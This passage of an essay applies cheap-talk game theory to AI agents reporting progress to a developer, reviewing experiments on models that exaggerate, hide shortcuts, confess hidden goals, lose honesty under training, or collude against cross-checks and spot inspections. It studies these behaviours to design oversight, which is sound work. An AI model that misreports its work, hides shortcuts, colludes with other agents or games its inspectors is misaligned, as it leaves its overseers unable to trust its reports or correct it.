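| 0 | None | All, in four intervals | Any agreed phrase | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.62 | 0.62–0.73 and 0.73–1 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | Below 0.84 | 0.84–1 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
| 1 | Below 0.94 | 0.94–1 | 0.54 | Over 0.999 |

Even a moderate penalty for lying makes A's messages far more informative. In the cheap-talk equilibrium, B would do better to let A set the effort than to listen to A and decide for itself. Kartik's results imply that the reverse is true when k is 0.25 or higher.

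In the second row, agents in both groups of high states claim that all the work remains, but in different words. Kartik assumes that the language has many phrases with the same literal meaning. At this bias, once k falls below about 0.0004, the four-interval equilibrium of cheap talk is possible again. Even a finished agent then claims that all the work remains. B can tell which interval the state is in only from the choice of phrase, so a developer who read the claims literally would learn nothing.

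Chen, Kartik and Sobel's argument for the most informative equilibrium also used a small penalty for lying. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2004) reaches the same conclusion for a uniformly distributed state and squared losses when the sender gives both a report that is penalized if false and an ordinary cheap-talk message.

Honesty training may discourage false statements more than omissions. Kartik considers a sender with a large bias who can also stay silent without penalty, and finds equilibria in which the sender never does so, because the receiver takes silence to mean the lowest state. Similarly, if the developer in the coding example assumes that A took a shortcut unless A explicitly denies it, A can't hide a shortcut without lying. In an ordinary message log, A can hide one by not mentioning it, because A has many innocent reasons to leave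 things out.

### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender. Four were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four were reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each prompt stated θ and b, explained what the sender wanted from the receiver and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

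There was no live receiver. The researchers collected messages for 200 states at each bias and fitted a statistical decoder that estimated the state from the message. To measure vagueness, they calculated the mutual information and counted the intervals that the messages distinguished. To see whether the messages were literally true, they compared the number in each message with the true state. The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

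| Bias b | Mutual information ÷ entropy, most informative equilibrium | Mutual information ÷ entropy, language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than any equilibrium allows. They added the bias to the true state and stated the result, rather than naming an interval. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they stated were within 0.002 of θ + b. This figure covers all three prompts, so the models exaggerated even after being told that honesty was important.

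The messages were therefore both false and highly informative. Joel Sobel's definitions of lying and deception, which Blume, Lai and Lim give in a survey of cheap-talk experiments, separate these two properties. A sender lies if it believes its message is false in the ordinary sense of the words, and deceives if a different message would have led the receiver to a better action. The models' numbers were lies, if a model can be said to believe anything, but they didn't deceive a decoder that had learned to subtract b. A developer who took the numbers at face value would have been wrong by b every time.

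Honesty training may explain how much the models revealed, but the experiment can't distinguish its effect from self-interest because the prompts didn't explain how the receiver would interpret the message. Kartik's model is consistent with an effect of honesty training, since at k = 1 the sender claims almost exactly θ + b except near the ends of the range. However, a purely selfish sender would also claim θ + b if it expected to be believed.

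The models also had nothing to gain from being vague. When a decoder has learned a sender's habits, the sender loses less by revealing everything than by naming intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague benefited them.

The researchers tested whether the models could produce the equilibrium messages. When told how many intervals to use, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20–99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The older models did so in at most 0.5%. Following this hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. When the researchers asked for an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly gave the true intervals instead, in 9–35% of messages. The other models may have been fitting a familiar pattern to whatever number they were given.

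At first, the decoder scored GPT-5.5's messages at b = 0.01 far too low, at 0.17 when their true informativeness was 0.54. GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals exactly in 80% of these messages. But some messages identified an interval by number, such as "Interval 7", while others gave endpoints such as 0.51 and 0.74, and the decoder placed all these numbers on one scale. A developer who uses software to summarise agents' logs could make the same kind of mistake.

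### People in the same game

People also reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had pairs of subjects play a version with five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9). The receiver earned most by choosing an action equal to the state, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded the state by a fixed gap. In different sessions the gap was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. The theory allows exact reports at the smallest gap and only babbling at the largest.

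As predicted, the subjects communicated less when the gap was larger, and their average earnings were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But their messages remained informative even at a gap of 4. When a sender said "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%. The average state after this message was 3.25, but it would have been 5 if the messages had carried no information.

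Cai and Wang explain this with a mix of player types. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe whatever they hear. More sophisticated senders name the action they want, which is the best message to send to a receiver who believes it, and the matching receivers subtract the gap from what they hear. At a gap of 4, a truthful sender says "5" in state 5 and a more sophisticated sender says "5" in state 1, which are the two most common cases in the data. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types.

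The language models behaved almost uniformly like the senders who name the action they want. This made them easier to decode than people, because a reader who knows the bias b can subtract it from the message without guessing whether the sender is truthful. A team of different models might lose this advantage.

The subjects showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds, but overcommunication doesn't always last. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) studied a game with two senders whose preferences the receiver didn't know. The senders also revealed more than predicted at first, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

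### Messages between language-model agents

Cheap talk can also affect what language-model agents do, apart from any information it carries. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played four games with two actions each, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game with no real conflict. Each pair played ten rounds. Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 64% of the time, and many alternated. When they could first exchange one non-binding sentence, the rate fell to 19%, and average payoffs rose in all four games.

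Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. An earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), also found steadier play in most cases, although its prompts told agents to treat each other's statements cautiously. In both studies, the agents announced their intentions and had no private facts to report. The results give developers some reason to let agents talk, but they are not evidence that the agents' self-reports are true.

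Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studies how agents find out a fact before they report it. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, by giving up a reward of its own and paying a fee. The partner can then post a warning.

In one experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the fee and the agent's share of the team payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just too small to cover the fee and always paid when its share was just large enough. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where paying would leave it worse off, and it sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent when explaining its choice. In the coding example, A and B share every cost, so this conflict doesn't arise, but it would if each agent paid for its own computing time.

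Scoring the team as a whole didn't protect the warnings either. Malenfant tried to improve the team's results with GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions in response to scores. With Muse Spark 1.1, the success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for the hidden fact fell from 51% to 0.3%. The rewritten instructions relied on a pattern in the task, where the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant broke this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. The optimised agents hadn't become dishonest, but they almost never learned the facts they would have needed to give a warning.

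Malenfant could prevent this by changing what the optimisation rewarded. A second method, CREDIT, replays each episode with and without the costly search and scores how much the search improved the result. Agents optimised this way kept looking for the hidden fact under all three patterns, although the smaller models often failed to act on the warnings.

### Paying for honest admissions

A shared reward gives A no reason to report information that B can't use, so a developer may want to reward honest reports separately. Researchers at OpenAI have trained a model to write a confession after its main answer. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't change the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lose any of that reward by admitting that it broke a rule.

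Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method that uses examples instead of a reward. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address.

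The original model always denied having a hidden goal when asked. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and wrongly confessed in at most 1% of runs where it had no hidden goal. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the goal's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original model. The training didn't make the model any less likely to carry out the hidden goal.

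This is an impressive result for training that never mentioned hidden goals, but the goal was written in the model's instructions, and the model confessed to having been given it whether or not it had achieved it. A's own shortcuts wouldn't appear in any instructions, so A could report them only if it noticed and remembered them.

Rewarding confessions raises a further objection, because a confession is itself a message that A is rewarded for sending. The judge rewards whatever it believes is honest, so the judge's reaction matters to A. 凤凰网 reports a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI that illustrates the concern. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 promised a supervisor not to edit a file, although finishing its task required editing it. The researchers had fine-tuned one copy to believe that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, and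 another copy to believe the reverse. The first copy broke its promise in 87% of cases and the second in 9%, so the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

Whether a reward for confessions favours the truth depends on what the judge can check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this problem in single small models. In one task, a model reads a short program and can call it correct or call it buggy and supply an input on which it fails. A checker can confirm that such an input works, but the reward pays for "correct" without any check. Let *d* be the payment for saying "correct", *r* the payment for a working example of a bug, and *p* the share of the model's examples that work. On a buggy program, honesty pays more on average if

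pr > d

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this condition in seven settings. Honesty never collapsed when the starting model met it. When the model fell well short, it learned to give the unchecked answer. Just below the threshold, honesty could recover because training also improved the model's examples, which raised p. When rewards were instead given at random, at the same average rate, honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold.

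When an agent is asked to confess to taking a shortcut, a judge can confirm the shortcut if the agent says where it is, but can hardly confirm that the agent took none. Suppose the judge confirms 70% of true admissions and finds 20% of the shortcuts that the agent denies. If each confirmed admission and each unrefuted denial earns a reward of 1, an agent that took a shortcut expects 0.7 from admitting it and 0.8 from denying it, so training would teach it to deny. For admitting to have the higher expected reward, a confirmed admission would have to earn more than 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

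Much larger rewards for confessing create new problems. When the reward exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, an agent scores higher by taking a shortcut and confessing than by doing clean work. A developer can avoid this by applying the confession's score only to the text of the confession, so that it never reinforces the work. Large rewards can also produce false confessions. When pr was three times d, Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy, even though they got no reward for doing so. The habit of reporting bugs had spread to correct programs.

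Rewards for stated confidence are easier to design, because the developer eventually learns whether the answer was right. Suppose A states confidence q and loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. If A is right 70% of the time, its expected loss is lowest at q = 0.7, so it does best to report its true chance of success. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a method that adds a score for stated confidence to the usual reward for correct answers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning made stated confidence less accurate than before training. Adding the score reversed this without reducing the number of correct answers.

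### Does honesty survive training on a team reward?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested released models without training them further in the game, so their results can't show how the models would write after thousands of attempts at a shared task. In Kartik's model k is fixed, but a language model's reluctance to lie comes from training, and more training can change it.

Whether training makes A honest probably depends on what it is reporting. A shared payoff supports A's honesty about the work remaining, but not about a shortcut that B can't use. If admissions also lead to reviews that lower A's reward, training directly discourages honesty.

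Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show that last case most clearly, though their models worked alone. On one logic task, after training below the threshold, the models gave the unchecked answer almost every time. A probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from their internal activity, so the models had kept the information but stopped reporting it. Honesty in earlier tests does little to protect against training that rewards something else.

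Models are also not fully truthful even after extensive training. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data.

The order of training can affect how honest a model remains. On a harder version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for answers it could prove, then switched to a reward that slightly favoured bluffing. The model remained at least 67% honest in all three runs. When they used the second reward from the start, the same model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 rounds of updates. The early training had made the model better at proving its honest answers, so those answers still received enough reward to compete with bluffing. A developer might likewise train A to find and document its shortcuts before introducing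 the team reward, but this would help only if a judge kept rewarding the admissions.

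## Whether comparing several agents' reports or checking some of them helps

So far the developer has relied only on A's report of what A did. Suppose the developer gives a third agent, C, access to A's workspace. C shares the team's reward and can judge for itself how much work remains and whether A took a shortcut. It can't observe A's confidence or plans, so the developer still depends on A's reports for those.

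### Averaging honest reports

If A and C are both sincere, a second report helps because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose each estimates θ with a root-mean-square error of 0.115, which is a variance of 0.0132. If the errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a variance of

(0.0132 + 0.0132)/4 = 0.0066

and the root-mean-square error falls to 0.081. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 0.0132 × (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8 that is 0.0119, and adding more agents with the same correlation could never bring it below 0.0106. Agents that run on one model and read the same files probably make many of the same mistakes, so a developer may gain more from one different model than from several extra copies.

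The same applies to shortcuts. Suppose again that A takes a shortcut in 20% of jobs, and that each agent notices 60% of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of the clean jobs. If the agents' errors are independent, 100 jobs turn out as follows on average.

| | Jobs with a shortcut | Clean jobs | Chance of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents report one | 7.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Only one agent does | 9.6 | 14.4 | 40% |
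| Neither does | 3.2 | 64.8 | 5% |

With A's report alone, the chance of a shortcut was 60% after a warning and 10% after none.

Averaging can't remove a distortion that both agents introduce. If each adds 0.04 to its estimate, the average is also 0.04 too high.

### Asking the agents in turn

Now suppose that A and C know θ exactly, and that the developer grants computing time to match what they report. Both want θ + b, with b = 0.04. Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two experts one after the other in *A model of expertise* (2001). They proved that no equilibrium reveals everything, and that if both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker never gains from consulting both.

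Exact reporting fails because the agents can gain by lying. Suppose the developer could always work out θ from the two reports. When 0.53 of the work remains and A says so, C would prefer any grant between 0.53 and 0.61 to 0.53, so nothing C reports can be allowed to produce one of those grants. Now suppose that only 0.50 remains but A still claims 0.53. C wants 0.54, and 0.53 is the closest it can get, so it backs up A's lie and both agents gain.

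If two experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can reveal the whole truth. Agents that write to a common log are like experts who speak in turn, since C can read A's claim before making its own. A developer who wants independent reports has to ask each agent separately.

### When disagreement can enforce the truth

When two agents report separately, neither knows what the other will say, so the developer can try to deter misreporting through its response to a mismatch. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the exact condition for this to work. Suppose A reports x and C reports a different figure y. If C is telling the truth, the developer's response must not be one that A prefers to y, so it can't fall between y and y + 2b. If A is telling the truth, it can't fall between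 x and x + 2b. Exact reports are an equilibrium if, for every possible pair of reports, the developer has a response that avoids both ranges.

When both agents want more time, the lower of the two figures always falls outside both ranges. The developer can therefore believe the lower claim, and neither agent can gain by exaggerating alone. This works for biases of any size, and the developer needs to know only their direction.

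Opposite biases are harder to handle. Suppose A wants 0.1 more than θ and C wants 0.1 less. If A reports 0.501 and C reports 0.5, the developer must choose a response of at most 0.301 or at least 0.7. Any response in between would reward A for lying when θ is 0.5 or C for lying when θ is 0.501. With equal and opposite biases, Ambrus and Takahashi's condition holds up to a bias of 1/4 each. Beyond that, the range from 0 to 1 is too short to include a response that deters lying for every mismatch.

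Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found a way to avoid punishments when there is more than one quantity to report. Suppose the login system has two modules, and A wants extra time only for the first and C only for the second. The developer asks A about the second module and C about the first. Neither agent's report affects the decision it is biased about, so both tell the truth, even if their biases are very large. The reports can't contradict each other because they cover different modules, so the developer never has to decide which agent to disbelieve.

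Ambrus and Takahashi show that comparing reports can still fail when the possible states are limited. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare, with advice from one analyst who favours education and another who favours the military. The spending needs they report can add up to more than the whole budget, in which case the reports can't both be true. The policymaker must still choose a response, and if the analysts' biases are large and differ enough in direction, no response deters both analysts from misreporting.

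### What the punishment assumes about the developer

In economic models, the receiver does whatever seems best given its beliefs. A punishment therefore works only if a mismatch between reports leads the developer to a belief that justifies the punishment. The usual definition of equilibrium allows any belief after a mismatch, since mismatches never occur when both agents are honest. In the simplest punishment, which Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders", the receiver answers every disagreement with an action that is bad for both senders. But a developer who reads reports of 0.501 and 0.5 would hardly conclude that 0.7 of the work remains.

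Unlike the receiver in these models, a developer can write the punishment into software regardless of what they believe. The main difficulty is then honest mistakes. If A and C each have a root-mean-square error of 0.115, their reports will almost never match. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lower claim is on average 0.065 too low. Its mean squared error is 0.0132, the same as for one agent alone, so a developer who believes the lower claim loses all the benefit of averaging unless they correct for the shortfall.

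Theorists have tested these equilibria by adding small errors to what the senders observe. Battaglini showed that when the senders report on one quantity and their biases are sufficiently large, full revelation is no longer an equilibrium if each sender occasionally observes a random state. *Almost fully revealing cheap talk with imperfectly informed senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2014) showed that equilibria close to full revelation can exist despite small errors if the range of states is large enough. But Lu (2017) showed that if equilibria must be robust to a broader class of errors, the only ones left are those in which messages name intervals, as with a single sender.

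Uncertainty about what the agents want seems to be less of a problem. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) shows that whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one that works when the receiver is uncertain about the senders' biases.

*Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about intervals without adding errors. It assumes that a higher claim by either sender always raises the receiver's response, which is reasonable if the receiver might have misread one of the messages. Believing only the lower claim breaks this rule, because raising the higher claim changes nothing. Under this assumption, with a uniform state and squared losses, senders biased in the same direction convey no more than the least biased of them could alone. If both agents have b = 0.04, the limit is four intervals, which remove 84% of the variance.

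A second agent would help if its bias were −0.04 instead. Under Lu's rules, the intervals would then lengthen by 0.16 at each step up to the middle one and shorten by 0.16 at each step after it. Five intervals fit, with lengths of 0.072, 0.232, 0.392, 0.232 and 0.072, and they remove 91% of the variance.

Averaging reports works best when their errors are independent. But Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) point out in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* that comparing reports can't expose a lie if the experts' information is uncorrelated. If both experts see the same thing, a mismatch proves that at least one of them lied, but not which. To deter lying, the decision-maker therefore needs a response that hurts both experts whatever they saw.

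Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response exists if the experts have identical preferences and have gathered the information they would most like the decision-maker to have. In their example, the evidence makes one of two possible states either 30% or 60% likely, and in either case the experts want the decision-maker to believe the other figure. If their reports conflict, the decision-maker settles on 40% and takes an action the experts like less than the one it would take after truthful reports. An expert therefore does worse by lying alone, although two experts who tell the same lie get the action they want.

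### Agents that share one payoff

A and C have the same payoff, so whenever one would gain if the developer believed something false, the other would too. If the true amount is 0.50 and both claim 0.54, their reports match and the developer grants 0.54, which is the amount both want. A developer who only compares their reports can't distinguish this from two honest reports of 0.54.

Lu calls an equilibrium collusion-proof if no group of senders can change their messages together in a way that benefits them all. For two agents with identical payoffs, this means that in every state the pair must already be getting the response it likes best of all those any two messages could produce. A single sender choosing among its messages faces the same condition, so Crawford and Sobel's theorem applies to the pair. With b = 0.04 for both, the developer is back to four intervals, and adding more agents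 of the same kind wouldn't change that.

This step is an inference from the models, since Lu's theorem about collusion assumes that the senders' biases differ. The closest published support is *Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013), which studies experts who collude in what they disclose. Under fairly general conditions, a decision-maker can get full disclosure only if no other outcome would be better for some experts and worse for none. A and C don't meet this condition because both prefer θ + 0.04 to θ. They would meet it if C wanted less time than θ, since any departure from θ would then hurt one of them.

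The agents may be able to lie together without communicating. Copies of one model with similar prompts may make the same choice. Training could also lead agents to lie together one step at a time if the developer always believes the lower claim. While C is honest, A loses nothing by claiming 0.54 when the truth is 0.50. Once A claims 0.54, C can raise the grant to 0.52 by claiming 0.52, and both agents score better.

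A harsher rule, such as granting no time after a mismatch, would block this route because the first agent to exaggerate would lose heavily. Agents that could agree on a figure in advance would still evade the rule, and honest agents would be penalized whenever their estimates differed.

Experiments with people mostly test senders with opposite interests. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, showed two senders a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the guess to be positive and the other negative, and both paid more for bigger lies. Although the decision-maker could in theory have learned enough to guess correctly every time, hearing from both senders led to no better decisions than hearing from one, and the total spent on lies roughly doubled.

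This fits a theoretical result about senders who have opposite interests and incur a penalty for lying. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) finds equilibria in which the decision-maker learns everything, but they depend on implausible beliefs. In the plausible equilibria, the senders mix truth with lies except in extreme states.

Albertazzi and colleagues also review earlier experiments. An additional expert didn't improve decisions in two experiments with a one-dimensional state, but in one with several dimensions, two senders conveyed more information than one sender did, consistent with Battaglini's theory.

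Albertazzi and colleagues' senders had an incentive to expose each other, so their results don't show what agents with one payoff would do. A direct test would train two agents on a shared reward that depends on the developer's grant, which software would always set as if the lower claim were true. If the inference is right, both claims should rise above the truth together. Comparing agents that can write to each other with agents that can't would show whether they need to communicate to inflate their claims together.

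### Spot checks

A developer can also inspect the work itself. Suppose a false report gains A an amount g, the developer catches it with probability p, and being caught reduces A's payoff by F. Lying changes A's expected payoff by g − pF, so honesty pays when

pF ≥ g

In the earlier repair example, A gains 0.08 when B repairs a shortcut, but the review lowers A's payoff by 0.1, so A is 0.02 better off hiding the shortcut. If the developer inspects 20% of jobs and always finds the shortcut in those it inspects, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to cancel that gain. If it inspects only 5%, the penalty has to be 0.4. If inspections find only half the shortcuts, both penalties must double.

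Unlike comparison, inspection works even if the agents lie together, because their agreement doesn't change the code. A developer could inspect every job on which A and C disagree and a random sample of the rest. That would catch any agent that lied alone, but only the random sample could catch agents that lied together, so the sampling rate must be high enough to deter them by itself.

The developer also has to keep inspecting after the agents have become honest. Inspections then take time and find nothing, so it is tempting to skip them, but if the developer does, the agents will benefit from lying again. Using software to select jobs for inspection at random avoids this temptation.

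Estimates need a different penalty from yes-or-no facts. A fixed penalty for any wrong figure would hit nearly every honest estimate of the remaining work. Allowing a margin for honest errors of around 0.115 would also allow A to add the 0.04 it wants. Suppose the developer instead subtracts c times the squared error from A's payoff whenever an inspection reveals the true amount. If the developer takes the figures at face value, A does best by exaggerating by

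b/(1 + pc)

With b = 0.04, p = 0.1 and c = 30, A adds 0.01 instead of 0.04. A larger penalty reduces the exaggeration further but never to zero, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected penalty.

### When only some facts can be checked

No penalty deters a lie that the developer can never catch. Suppose A takes a shortcut in 20 of 100 jobs and knows which 10 of those shortcuts an inspection could find. If the penalty for lying is high enough, A admits those 10 and reports the other 90 jobs as clean. Ten of those 90 reports are false, but the developer could inspect all 90 jobs without finding a lie. A perfect inspection record therefore shows only that A is honest about the shortcuts inspections can find.

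But if A can't tell which shortcuts an inspection would find, each lie carries half the usual risk, and doubling the penalty makes A honest about every shortcut. A developer therefore has good reason to vary the inspections and keep the methods secret.

The kind of evidence available also matters. *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (Wolinsky) considers experts who share preferences that differ significantly from the decision-maker's. These experts convey no useful information if the decision-maker can't commit to a rule and the experts can't talk to each other. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (Cabau and Li, 2022) extends this model and shows that the experts can reveal everything if what they can prove points in the direction of their common bias.

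Agents that want more computing time may be in this favourable position, because they can point to each unfinished function. If the developer grants time only for unfinished work that the agents have demonstrated, the agents have a reason to show all of it. With shortcuts, by contrast, the agents want the developer to think the code is clean but can prove only that a shortcut exists, so their silence could mean either that there is none or that they are hiding one.

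### When the checks themselves matter to the agents

Penalties make A's payoff depend on what the developer finds, which raises the reader weight λ above zero. How much this matters depends on what the developer penalizes. Suppose an inspection that finds a shortcut reduces A's payoff by S even if A has admitted it, and by a further F if A has denied it. Admitting a shortcut leads to a certain loss of S, while denying it leads to an expected loss of p(S + F). Ignoring any effect on B, honesty then requires

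F ≥ S(1 − p)/p

At an inspection rate of 10%, the penalty for lying (F) has to be nine times the penalty for the shortcut (S). The developer has created most of A's reason to lie by punishing the shortcut. If S is zero and admissions have no other consequences, even a small F is enough to deter lying. This is also the reason for scoring confessions separately from the work.

Even then, A has an incentive to avoid statements that an inspector could prove false. "The login code is in good shape" is safer for A than "I disabled no security checks", so the developer needs to ask specific questions and require an answer. A also has an incentive to take its shortcuts where inspectors don't look. If the developer inspects reports that express concern more often than confident ones, A may learn to sound confident. Choosing jobs to inspect at random avoids this, but then the developer can't concentrate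 inspections on the jobs that seem most suspicious.

Checking reports can be useful even if agents aren't penalized for false ones. A developer who checks 300 randomly chosen reports and finds none that are false can be fairly confident that less than about 1% of all reports contain a lie that checking could catch. If the results never affect the agents' rewards or training, the developer will usually remain a passive reader.

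The checks also show the developer what was true when an agent sent a given message, which helps the developer learn the agents' code. If A's estimates have random errors of 0.115 and A adds 0.04 to each, about 130 checks will measure that exaggeration to within roughly 0.02, and the developer can then subtract it from later reports. But if A's reward depends on how much computing time it gets, and the corrected figures determine that time, A gains by exaggerating more to offset the correction. The exaggeration measured in the earlier checks would then no longer match A's reports.
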